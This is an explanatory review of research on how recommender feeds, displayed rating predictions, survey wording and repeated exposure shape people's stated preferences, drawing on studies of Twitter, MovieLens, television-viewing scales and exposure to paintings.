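# How repeated exposure changes what people say they want to see, and whether reflection escapes it

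## What it means for a stated or reflective preference to be shaped

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and in what order. On most large social media platforms, the system estimates how likely someone is to click on an item, watch it to the end, reply to it or share it, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top of the feed. Critics of this design have long proposed asking people what they want to see and ranking by their answers.

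Parts of that proposal are now in use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported in October that Facebook users can add or remove interests by prompting a chatbot. According to Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Facebook's owner, Meta, combines those instructions with the signals it already collects, so clicks and watch time still count.

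People say what they want to see after months or years of using a feed, so their answers may lack the independence from it that makes asking attractive. Exposure may have changed what they like or what they consider normal, and the wording of the question may change what they report. To the extent that exposure has shaped their answers, a platform that ranks by those answers is partly ranking by what it showed them before. Having people think harder before they answer may or may not reduce these effects.

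### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Suppose a woman watches short videos on the train home. Football clips turn up often and she watches most of them through, so the platform infers that she wants to see football. A preference inferred from behaviour is called a revealed preference. The idea comes from economics, where choosing one option over another counts as evidence of preferring it.

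A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. For example, a user states a preference when she taps "no" on a prompt about whether she wants more football clips.

Suppose instead that she stops to think. She installed the app to follow her old club and to pick up recipes. She remembers that watching an hour of goals from leagues she doesn't follow usually leaves her irritated. So she says she wants clips of her old club and little other football. This is a reflective preference, what a person says she wants after considering her aims, reasons and past experience.

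Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish stated preferences, which a person can produce on demand, from reflective ones, which emerge over time as people work out competing goals and decide how they want a feed to use their attention. Other researchers use the terms more loosely and treat any survey answer as more reflective than a click, but tapping a survey button may involve no more thought than tapping a video.

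The woman's viewing and her answers conflict, and it isn't obvious which the platform should believe. Watch time is poor evidence of motive. Trattner points out that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it is true. Economists, however, have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because answers may fail to predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the questioner hopes to hear. Recommender companies reached a similar view for commercial reasons. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that the industry had largely dropped systems that used people's ratings because ratings were worse at predicting behaviour, which is a serious defect only if behaviour is what recommenders should predict.

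### Why rank by what people say

The best direct evidence for stated preferences as a ranking target comes from an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants viewed the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. They also judged how angry the author was and how far the tweet leaned left or right.

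Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer than a newest-first feed did. But time spent didn't seem to track what people said they wanted in the survey. They rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the newest-first feed.

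The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each "yes" as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty that each person had rated. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), lists the averages for all three feeds.

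| Feed | Anger of authors (0 to 4) | Partisanship (0 to 2) | Wanted by the reader (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.352 | 0.151 | 0.507 |
| Ranked by engagement | 0.545 | 0.202 | 0.526 |
| Re-ranked by stated preference | 0.402 | 0.163 | 0.892 |

Compared with the engagement feed, re-ranking cut anger by about a quarter and partisanship by about a fifth. The jump in the last column follows from how the re-ranked feed was constructed. But about half the tweets in the pool used for re-ranking came from the calmer newest-first feed, so even ten tweets picked at random would have averaged roughly 0.45 on anger. By this rough estimate, people's answers account for about a third of the fall in anger, and the change of pool accounts for the rest. The split for partisanship is similar.

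The answers also favored the reader's own political side. Almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues note that twenty tweets is a small pool, and that readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had included more of them.

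Participants at a workshop of 18 experts on seven large content-ranking platforms agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve user retention. Ranking still depends mostly on engagement, partly because people click far more often than they fill in surveys.

### The shaping problem

The audit took place at one point in time and treated the choice of whom to follow as a person's own, separate from the algorithm. The paper acknowledges that over a longer period the algorithm affects that choice too, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. The same worry applies to the survey answers, since someone who says she wants tweets like this one may have acquired that preference over years of using Twitter.

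The shaping problem is that a feed has helped to form the preference that is meant to steer it. Franklin and colleagues describe the general mechanism as a loop in which preferences lead to behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and leads to new preferences. A recommender that learns from behaviour and then influences it can drive this loop in one direction.

Suppose that during a World Cup the app shows the woman a few football clips, and she watches them because everyone at work is talking about the matches. The system sends more. By autumn she knows the players and has a favourite commentator. When the box asks whether she wants more football, she says yes and means it. Nobody has deceived her, and a platform that acts on her answer is doing what she asked. But if the app had shown her cycling clips that summer instead, she might now be saying yes to cycling.

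Past exposure, or the procedure of asking, can get into her answer at three points.

One is her taste. After many football clips she may simply like them more, or she may be sick of them.

Another is the set of beliefs and standards she judges by. A feed full of football may lead her to think that most people her age follow it, or that the app has little else to offer. It can also raise her standard for a good clip, so that after watching thirty-yard goals every evening she finds an ordinary goal dull.

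The last is the elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting a person to state a preference, including its wording, scale, examples and timing. The same woman may give different answers to "Do you want more football clips?" and "Would you miss football clips if they disappeared?" on the same evening. This can happen even if her feed hasn't changed her, though the feed may supply the examples the question uses or determine when it appears.

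Reflection could plausibly correct some of this. A person who reflects may notice a leading question, or realise that boredom on the train is a weak reason to want football. It is harder to see how she could correct a belief she has no reason to doubt, or discount a liking that feels like her own. Philosophers and economists sometimes appeal to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing those conditions is itself a matter of preference, and that some people feel their truest wishes emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones.

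A shaped preference is not necessarily a bad one. All tastes have causes, and people are usually glad to have acquired theirs. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they give weight to what people think about how their preferences formed. A woman who got into football through her feed may be delighted that she did. Whether a different feed would have changed what she says she wants to see is a narrower, factual question, and even that is hard to answer.

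### Why one person gives two answers

Asking her in June and again in September would show whether her answer had changed, but not whether the feed had changed it. Answers change for several reasons, and only some of them involve the feed.

Part of the change is random. She may have been tired in June or hit the wrong button, or she may have no firm view, so her answer varies from day to day.

She may also be using the scale differently. If she gave a routine goal four stars in June and a similar one three in September, she may have enjoyed both equally but come to expect more from a four-star goal.

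New information is another possibility. She may have learned that her old club now posts its own clips, or that an account she liked was passing off old footage as new. Her reasons for watching are the same, but she is applying them to new information.

A viewer's taste has changed in the strict sense if the same clip pleases her more or less than it did before, while her knowledge and her use of the rating scale have stayed the same.

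Quite a lot of the movement is noise, judging by studies that put the same question to the same people more than once. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% of them gave constant ratings, about half used two different answer categories, and the remaining 15% used three or more. A 2009 study had people rate movies repeatedly and found a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) of between 0.56 and 0.82 rating points, depending on the comparison. A half-star shift in one person's rating is therefore weak evidence that their preference has changed.

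The most detailed measurements concern a much graver choice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the details and the left-right position of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a span of up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6 to 20% of the time on average.

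People rarely changed their answers when seven of the eight details favoured one patient, but did so considerably more often when the details favoured different patients. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern with clips, with the woman being consistent about videos she loves or can't stand and erratic about the many in between. People who deliberated longer also gave slightly less consistent answers, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the scenario. This association doesn't establish a cause, but it counts against assuming that slower answers are more consistent.

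Keswani and colleagues did not vary exposure, since everyone saw the same kind of scenarios on a similar schedule. Their 6 to 20% is therefore a baseline for how much answers change when no feed is influencing them. They also did not study media, and the figure may well be too high or too low for football clips, where much less is at stake.

Keswani and colleagues did find hints of something besides noise. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less similar the models were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the one or two details that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have been settling on a view through practice, in which case the later answers are the better ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't settle which it was,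 because they don't show why people changed.

### A test that separates shaping from noise

Noise mostly cancels out in large groups. If two large groups of people are alike at the start, random wavering should move both by about the same amount. This suggests a test with four steps.

1. Ask everyone the question, then assign people at random to different amounts of exposure.
2. After some weeks, return both groups to the same conditions.
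3. Ask the same question again.
4. Compare the change in one group with the change in the other.

In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people use the same video app. Half get extra football clips for four weeks while the other half keep their ordinary feed. Then everyone has the ordinary feed for two weeks, and the researchers ask again whether people want more football clips. All the numbers in this table are invented, but an experiment in which some people spent four weeks without Facebook followed roughly the same plan.

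| | Extra football | Ordinary feed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Said yes before | 400 | 400 |
| Moved from no to yes | 180 | 110 |
| Moved from yes to no | 80 | 90 |
| Said yes after | 500 | 420 |
| Net change | +100 | +20 |

In the extra-football group 260 people gave a new answer, which sounds like a lot of shaping. But 200 people in the other group did so as well, with no extra football at all. Nor is the net gain of 100 the right figure, because the ordinary-feed group also rose by 20. Perhaps there was a big tournament that month. The estimate of shaping is the difference between the two changes:

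(500 − 400) − (420 − 400) = 80 people in 1,000, or 8 percentage points.

The comparison group matters even more if the researchers look only at people who began by saying no. In the extra-football group, 180 of those 600 people later said yes, but so did 110 of 600 with the ordinary feed, so the extra football can't be credited with all 180 changes. When people waver at random, some of those who first say "no" will say "yes" the next time.

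Noise also determines how many people such a test needs. With 1,000 in each group, the 8-point estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 100 in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be about 13 points and the result would be compatible with no effect, which is a problem for small field studies of feeds.

The return to the same conditions is easy to overlook, but it matters because "more football clips" means more than a person is getting now. A woman whose feed is two-thirds football may say no to more even though she likes football better than ever, and a woman who has seen none for a month may say yes with no change in taste. Putting both back on the same feed gives the question the same meaning for each of them. However, this method misses any effect that fades within two weeks, because it will be gone before anyone asks. If a platform acts on answers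 people give mid-session, those short-lived effects matter too, and researchers would have to measure them separately.

A positive result shows that exposure changed people's answers, but not how. The 8-point difference could arise because people like football more, believe the app has nothing better, or interpret "more" differently. To separate these explanations, researchers must add to the design, for example by giving both groups the same facts before asking, or by having people choose between pairs of clips instead of rating them. To measure how the question itself affects answers, they also need to randomly assign half of each group a different wording, because they can't detect its effect if everyone answers the same question.

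How much a preference appears to have shifted also depends on what it is compared with. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes the same idea by comparing how a person's preferences develop under one recommendation policy with how they would have developed under a reference policy. It limits both the total shift and the shift in any single step. In the football example, the reference is the ordinary feed, which years of engagement ranking have shaped. Using a newest-first feed, or no feed, as the reference would give a different number. What both groups watched before the experiment also affects their preferences, so the test measures the effect of four more weeks of football and can't show what either group would have wanted without the app.

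## How displayed scores and question wording change ratings of films and television

Of the three points where influence can enter an answer, the elicitation is the easiest to study because an experimenter can change the question without changing a person's viewing history.

Seeing a number can pull a person's own answer toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate how many African countries were in the United Nations. The meaningless number from the wheel shifted their estimates. Film sites ran into this problem early because those that predict ratings often show the prediction near where users enter their own.

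Most people don't know the right answer to that question. A film rating has no right answer, and someone who has just watched a comedy ought to know how much she liked it, so it wasn't obvious that a displayed score would change her rating.

### Re-rating films beside a false prediction

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that computer scientists at the University of Minnesota built for research. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues ran three experiments with its users. In one, people re-rated films shown with predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had set one point above or below the person's earlier rating. In another, people rated films for the first time, and some saw skewed predictions while a control group saw the site's actual predictions. The third compared three rating scales.

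*Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a university lecture that covers the study, reports that people who re-rated films gave the same rating about 60% of the time. They were more consistent when the page displayed an accurate prediction, so some of what looks like a stable opinion may come from seeing the old number again. False predictions shifted ratings towards the number shown. *Good ratings gone bad* (2003), a press release on innovations-report, describes some people switching from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. People change many of their ratings anyway, so a single switch proves little. The better evidence is that ratings tended to move in the direction the predictions had been altered, which the researchers had chosen at random.

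People who received inaccurate predictions were less satisfied with the system, and Joseph Konstan, one of the group's leaders, said that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. However, their complaint was about the quality of the predictions, and a person can think predictions are poor without realising that her own rating has moved. In this study, ratings moved even though people could tell good predictions from bad ones.

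Many of these ratings relied on memory. Someone who can't recall whether a thriller deserved three stars or four might sensibly use the score shown on the site as a reminder. To rule this out, researchers needed people to rate something they had just seen.

### Rating an episode just after watching it

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reported three laboratory experiments of this kind in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), which lists the average rating in each group. They published the work in a journal in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

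In the first experiment, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of an episode they had never seen of a little-known situation comedy, then rated it from one to five stars, with half stars allowed. Six groups of 28 to 31 people each saw a predicted rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had made up. Some saw it before the episode and some after, but always before they gave their own rating. A control group of 29 saw no prediction.

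The researchers also varied how reliable the system sounded. Most groups read that "our recommender system" predicted they would give the episode that rating. Two groups read instead that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative.

The control group gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. People who saw the confident prediction before watching gave it 3.48 if the prediction was high and 2.78 if it was low. When people saw the prediction after watching, the averages were 3.43 and 2.88. With the tentative wording, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

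In the second experiment, a working recommender system made the predictions. It used 197 new participants' ratings of programmes they knew to pick each of them an unfamiliar programme with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5. The researchers then showed each participant the true prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5 points, the prediction lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised number rated the programme 0.40 points above the true prediction, and people who saw the lowered number rated it 0.12 points below. Seeing the true prediction made almost no difference to the average rating, which was 0.13 points above the prediction, compared with 0.14 for people who saw no number.

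The third experiment used jokes so that each person could respond to many different changes to the predicted ratings. After rating 50 jokes to train the system, 61 people rated 40 more, each shown with a predicted rating. The researchers had shifted 30 of these predictions up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. The effect on people's ratings grew roughly linearly with the size of the shift.

Dividing the difference in ratings by the difference in displayed numbers makes the three experiments comparable. In every row of the table, the high and low displayed numbers are 3 points apart.

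| What people rated and saw | Difference in ratings, high minus low | Points moved per point of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, invented number before watching | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy, invented number after watching | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy, invented number from a "tentative" system | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various programmes, real prediction altered | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real prediction altered | 1.06 | 0.35 |

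A later review by Adomavicius and colleagues, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports that ratings typically shift by 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed score, whether people are rating films, television, songs or jokes. The direction does seem consistent across all four, but 0.35 is the figure for jokes. The television experiments with a confident prediction imply an effect half to two-thirds as large. The effect may be larger for jokes because people rated forty in a row, each with a number next to it, and each joke gave them less to judge than a whole episode would.

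People also varied widely in how they responded. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the alterations and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some people followed the numbers closely, while others ignored them or moved slightly in the opposite direction.

The journal paper concludes that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. If so, people treat the prediction partly as evidence about the programme, and a warning could protect them. The data suggest this but do not establish it. The confident wording produced a difference of 0.70 points and the tentative wording 0.25, but with about 30 people in each group, the 0.45-point gap between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. A warning may therefore remove most of the effect or hardly any of it.

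### Prices and crowd averages

Nothing depended on the ratings in these experiments, so participants may have given them little thought. In later experiments described in the 2022 review, people could buy digital songs by naming their own price, up to 99 cents, after seeing a predicted star rating that the researchers had sometimes altered. Each extra star raised the price people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. They answered in cents rather than stars, so they weren't just repeating the number they had seen.

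In a study of jokes, showing people the average rating from other users pulled their own ratings about as far as showing them a personal prediction did. Showing both together had no more effect than showing one.

This finding is probably the most relevant to social media, where feeds rarely show a predicted star rating but often show how many people liked a post. Like counts may well work similarly, although Adomavicius and colleagues list social influence among the topics that still need testing.

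### How an anchored rating returns to the system

A recommender system learns from people's ratings. If its predictions have influenced those ratings, it learns partly from its own predictions. Suppose a man would give a certain kind of thriller three stars if he saw no prediction, and that seeing one moves his rating 35% of the way towards the predicted score.

1. The site predicts that he will give a new thriller 4 stars, and displays that number.
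2. He watches it and gives it 3.35 instead of 3 (assuming the site accepts decimals).
3. The site adds 3.35 to its training data as his opinion. It moves its prediction for the next thriller halfway towards that rating, from 4 to 3.68.
4. He sees 3.68 beside the next thriller, likes the film exactly as much as the last one, and gives it 3.24.

The last column of this table gives the site's predictions for a man with the same taste who ignores the number and always answers 3.

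| Thriller | Prediction he sees | Rating he gives | Prediction if he ignored the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00 | 3.35 | 4.00 |
| Second | 3.68 | 3.24 | 3.50 |
| Third | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Fourth | 3.31 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Write *a* for the pull of the number and *w* for the share of the gap that the site closes after each rating. Each new rating then multiplies the site's error by

1 − *w*(1 − *a*).

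With *w* at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.675 for the man who is anchored and 0.5 for the man who isn't. The site still corrects itself when he is anchored, but it needs six ratings instead of four to get within a tenth of a star of his real opinion. Cosley's group expected something similar for films whose scores someone had inflated with fake ratings, because the users whose honest ratings should lower the score would see the inflated score first.

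Anchoring also makes the site look more accurate than it is. Its first prediction was one star too high, but the rating that followed was only 0.65 stars below that prediction. A company that checks its predictions against later ratings will overestimate how well it predicts its users' tastes.

The example understates the problem because the man watches every thriller, whatever the prediction. If the site had wrongly predicted 1.5 stars, he would probably have skipped the film, and the site would never have received the rating that could correct the prediction. Real systems also use each person's ratings to make predictions for other people, so an error in one person's ratings can affect what the system predicts for others.

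Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated the loop over time. Anchored ratings made predictions less accurate and left simulated users with less relevant and less varied items. Doubling the bias more than doubled the damage, which was greater for less popular items. Deliberately altering the predictions for a few items, even briefly, had lasting effects on what users consumed. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose, but they suggest that the reassuring calculation for one man and his thrillers doesn't hold for a whole site.

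### Removing the anchor

To reduce the bias that displayed predictions introduce into ratings, a site can change what it displays or try to correct the ratings afterwards. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating, including a number out of five and a graphic that ran from "hate it" to "love it" (Emory Business, *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*). None of the seven designs removed the bias, but graphics produced less of it than numbers did, partly because people relied more on a prediction when it was in the same format as the rating they had to give.

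When people saw a list of recommended items without any ratings, the researchers found no discernible effect on the ratings those people gave later. When such a list included predicted ratings, people's later ratings showed the usual bias. Telling people that a system has picked something for them therefore seems to have little effect on their ratings unless a score comes with it.

Hiding scores entirely has a drawback, because they help people decide what to watch. Showing the score while people choose and hiding it when they rate may not stop it from affecting their ratings. In the comedy experiment, some people saw the number on a separate screen before the episode and rated the episode at least 20 minutes later, and their ratings still shifted. The 2022 review leaves open whether anyone can use a prediction to choose a film and then ignore it when rating the film.

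Correcting ratings afterwards looks easy on paper. If *p* is the prediction someone saw and *r* is the rating they gave, then the rating they would have given without it is

(*r* − *a* × *p*) / (1 − *a*).

For the man's first thriller, this gives (3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 = 3, which is correct. But the site doesn't know *a* for each person, so someone who ignored the prediction and thought the film was worth 3.35 would also have their rating cut to 3. Dividing by 0.65 also makes the random variation in ratings, which is already large, about 50% larger.

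Attempts to correct biased ratings have had mixed results. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* compared a redesigned display with an algorithm that adjusts ratings afterwards, and found the algorithm "very problematic". The 2022 review gives a more positive assessment of a method that estimates users' expectations and the quality of items from past ratings, because it predicted ratings more accurately. But a method can predict submitted ratings more accurately without getting closer to the ratings people would have given if they had seen no score. The 2023 journal version of *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases* concludes that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough, and proposes two methods that use additional information platforms could collect.

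These studies date from the era of star ratings. By the time of the 2022 review, Netflix had replaced predicted stars with a percentage match and asked viewers for a thumbs up or down. The review leaves that combination for future experiments to test. The older studies still suggest that anyone who builds a survey into a feed should keep scores off the screen until people have answered.

### What an answer scale tells people

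A question can influence people without displaying a score. *Response scales* (Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack, 1985) describes two experiments on how much television people watch, one with 132 participants and the other with 79 employees. Everyone chose their daily viewing time from a list of ranges. For some people the list ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For the others it ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours".

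Both lists have a break at two and a half hours, so the answers can be compared. In the first experiment, 16.2% of the people given the shorter times said they watched more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 37.5% of those given the longer times. With 132 people, the margin of error on this gap of 21 percentage points is about 15 points, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

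Few people keep a running total of their viewing, so they estimate, using the list of answers as a guide. They seem to assume that the middle of the list is about average and the ends are unusual. People shown the shorter times also gave lower estimates of how much television the average person watches.

The lists affected later answers too. People given the shorter times reported watching less television, yet they rated it as more important in their lives. In the second experiment, they were also less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. Their place on the list can explain this. Someone who watches two hours a day is near the top of the shorter list and may conclude that she watches more than most people, while on the longer list she is in the lowest category and two hours seems modest.

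The same thing could easily happen in a feed. Suppose an app asks the woman from the train how long she spends on football clips each day, with options from "under 5 minutes" to "over 30 minutes", and then asks whether she wants fewer of them. She picks the top option, feels she has overdone it and says yes. With options that went up to three hours, she might have said no. Even if a designer added the first question to help her think about her habits, she would still judge them against its list of options.

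### Changed taste or changed reports

The two television lists almost certainly changed only people's reports of their viewing, since the viewing had already happened. The ratings are harder to interpret because there is no independent record of how much someone enjoyed a comedy.

When people saw the prediction after the episode, it couldn't have changed their experience of watching, but their ratings still differed by 0.55 points. The difference was 0.70 points when they saw the prediction first. The extra 0.15 points may reflect a real change in enjoyment, but it is well within the margin of error, and an experiment this small could have missed a substantial effect of timing. Most of the difference probably arose when people chose a rating.

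The song prices don't overturn this reading. Naming a price is also a way of answering a question, and a displayed number can pull that answer in the same way, although paying more for a song suggests that the prediction affected something people acted on. The $102 payment in a Facebook trial raises a similar worry. The prices also don't show whether buyers enjoyed the songs more or just trusted the system's high ratings.

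Recommendations can influence people by changing their beliefs about a film before they have seen or rated it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed users' opinions of films they hadn't seen, and those opinions predicted what they would watch.

To find out whether a displayed score changes taste, researchers would have to remove the score, wait, and ask again, as in the test that separates shaping from noise. According to the 2022 review, little research had looked at whether the bias lasts even a day. If it disappears overnight, the man's taste has probably not changed, but the site still has his inflated rating and will recommend more thrillers because of it. Seeing more thrillers could then change how much he likes them.

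## Liking after repeated exposure to paintings and music

Someone who keeps seeing thrillers may come to like them more simply because they are familiar. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, a change in liking, usually upward, that comes only from having encountered something before. Designers can't remove people's earlier viewing before asking them a question, the way they can remove a displayed score from the screen.

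### Why familiar things please

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc published experiments in which people came to like things more after seeing them several times, even when the things meant nothing to them. In a typical experiment, people briefly saw Chinese characters. The experimenters then told them that each character stood for an adjective and asked whether its meaning was good or bad. People guessed more positive meanings for characters they had seen before than for new ones. In later work, people showed the same preference for images that had flashed by too quickly for them to say which ones they had seen.

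The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A picture is easier to take in the second time, which feels mildly pleasant, and people mistake that pleasure for a response to the picture itself.

In Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26. This means that someone who had seen an item before would rate it higher than someone who hadn't roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% if exposure had no effect. The effect was stronger when people saw unfamiliar things briefly and when some time passed before they gave their opinion. It was weaker for children and for drawings and paintings.

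Liking usually peaked after 10 to 20 showings, and in some experiments it then fell. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues re-examined the evidence and described the same rise and fall, a curve like an upside-down U. People often like a song more over the first few hearings and tire of it after many more. Fluency explains only the rise, since a picture is no harder to take in on the fortieth look than on the twentieth. The fall probably comes from boredom or from habituation, which is a weaker response to something after repeated contact with it. Anyone who builds mere exposure into a simulation of a recommender has to choose the number of exposures after which liking starts to fall.

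### Impressionist slides before a lecture

In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, Cutting (2003) suggested that mere exposure helps famous paintings stay famous. He took 66 pictures from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' work, and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have come across each one, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found the pictures 4,232 times in 980 books.

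Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 students on a perception course and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the more frequently reproduced one 59% of the time, and the preference was stronger when the difference in reproduction counts was larger. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and the pictures they recognised more often weren't reliably the ones they preferred. Students who had taken art history showed the same 59% preference as those who hadn't.

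Students may prefer the more often reproduced paintings because publishers choose better paintings to reproduce and students can see that they are better. Against this, Cutting reported that children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionism, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the children seemed to prefer bright colours, and an eye for quality may take years to develop.

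He therefore ran an experiment in which he controlled the exposure. At the start of each of 21 lectures, he showed a dozen or so slides for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the lesser-known picture in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the better-known one once. At a later class, 116 students saw the pairs side by side and picked the better-known picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the students two years earlier, who had seen no slides. The better-known picture's share fell in 41 of the 50 pairs where it changed.

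Three extra showings, or six seconds per picture, therefore seem to have shifted about nine choices in every hundred. That was enough to remove the preference for the better-known pictures but not to create a clear preference for the others. People made their choices 12 to 84 days after a showing, so the effect didn't depend on having just seen the picture.

The main weakness is that Cutting compared two year groups instead of assigning students at random. The later students might have given the same result if they already preferred obscure pictures. However, taste doesn't seem to shift much from one year to the next. In the year in between, a class of 112 students saw 25 of the pairs, with no slides beforehand, and chose the better-known picture 58% of the time, as often as the original students had for those pairs. A stronger design would have picked at random which picture in each pair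 got the extra showings.

### Kinkade and Millais

All the paintings in Cutting's experiments were by well-regarded artists. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that added a painter whom critics despise. The researchers thought that repeated looking helps people see what is in a picture, so exposure should make them like good pictures more and bad ones less.

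The experimenters chose landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, as good art, and pictures by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", as bad art. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical critique of the experiment, gives the details. The set contained 48 Kinkades and 12 Millaises. Students in the exposed group saw some pictures once and others five times over a term, much as in Cutting's course. A control group saw each picture once, for six seconds. Both groups rated how much they liked the pictures on a ten-point scale.

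| Painter | Control group | Repeated exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 | −0.88 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 | +0.45 |

Kinkade's fall is the firmer result, because the rise for Millais was small enough to be due to chance. In a press release from the University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, one of the researchers said that students liked Millais more after exposure and took this as a sign that quality matters. That goes further than the numbers allow. To show that exposure works differently on good and bad art, the researchers needed to show that the two changes differ from each other:

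(4.92 − 5.80) − (5.67 − 5.22) = −1.33 points.

This is a large gap on a ten-point scale, but their test for such a difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was probably too small to show whether the difference is real.

The control group also liked the Kinkades more than the Millaises. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* treats this as an embarrassment, since the researchers had assumed that Kinkade was the worse painter. But it fits their theory fairly well, because a bad picture may be one that people like at first and then tire of. The starting ratings also count against a rival explanation, that exposure strengthens people's initial reactions. In some earlier experiments it did, and people came to dislike unpleasant things even more. But Kinkade's pictures started slightly above the middle of the scale, and people still liked them less after repeated exposure.

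A more serious problem is that students saw four times as many Kinkades as Millaises. Five showings of one picture are well short of the 10 to 20 at which liking usually peaks. But if Kinkade's landscapes look much alike, students may have tired of the style after seeing so many of them. Within the exposed group, students preferred the Kinkades they had seen once to those they had seen five times, so repeating a particular picture seems to have had some effect of its own. They also liked the repeated Millaises slightly less than the ones they had seen once. That difference may be due to chance, but if looking again brings out the merits of good paintings, one would expect students to like the repeated Millaises more.

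Cutting replied to another critic in a later paper, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, objecting that one bad artist can't stand for all bad art. He wanted at least two good and two bad painters from the same period, with matching results within each pair. He was still happy to accept that exposure might work differently on good and bad art. He said he had never denied that quality matters, but had left it out of his account because he didn't know how to measure it.

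### Learning to see or getting used to it

While looking for more bad art, Meskin and colleagues considered Armen Eloyan's paintings. One critic had described his thick, unmixed paint as a flagrancy of taste. After a while, the researchers found the paintings smart and funny and began to like them. They dropped the paintings from the follow-up experiment because they reasoned that, by their own test, bad paintings should have become less likeable.

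This makes the theory very hard to refute. If researchers reclassify a painting as good whenever people warm to it, they will never find a bad painting that benefits from exposure. Judges who take no part in the experiment need to decide beforehand which pictures are good. The researchers' change of heart also shows how hard it is to tell by introspection why one's taste has changed. They may have learned to see what Eloyan was doing, or they may have got used to his paintings, and they would have reported liking them in either case.

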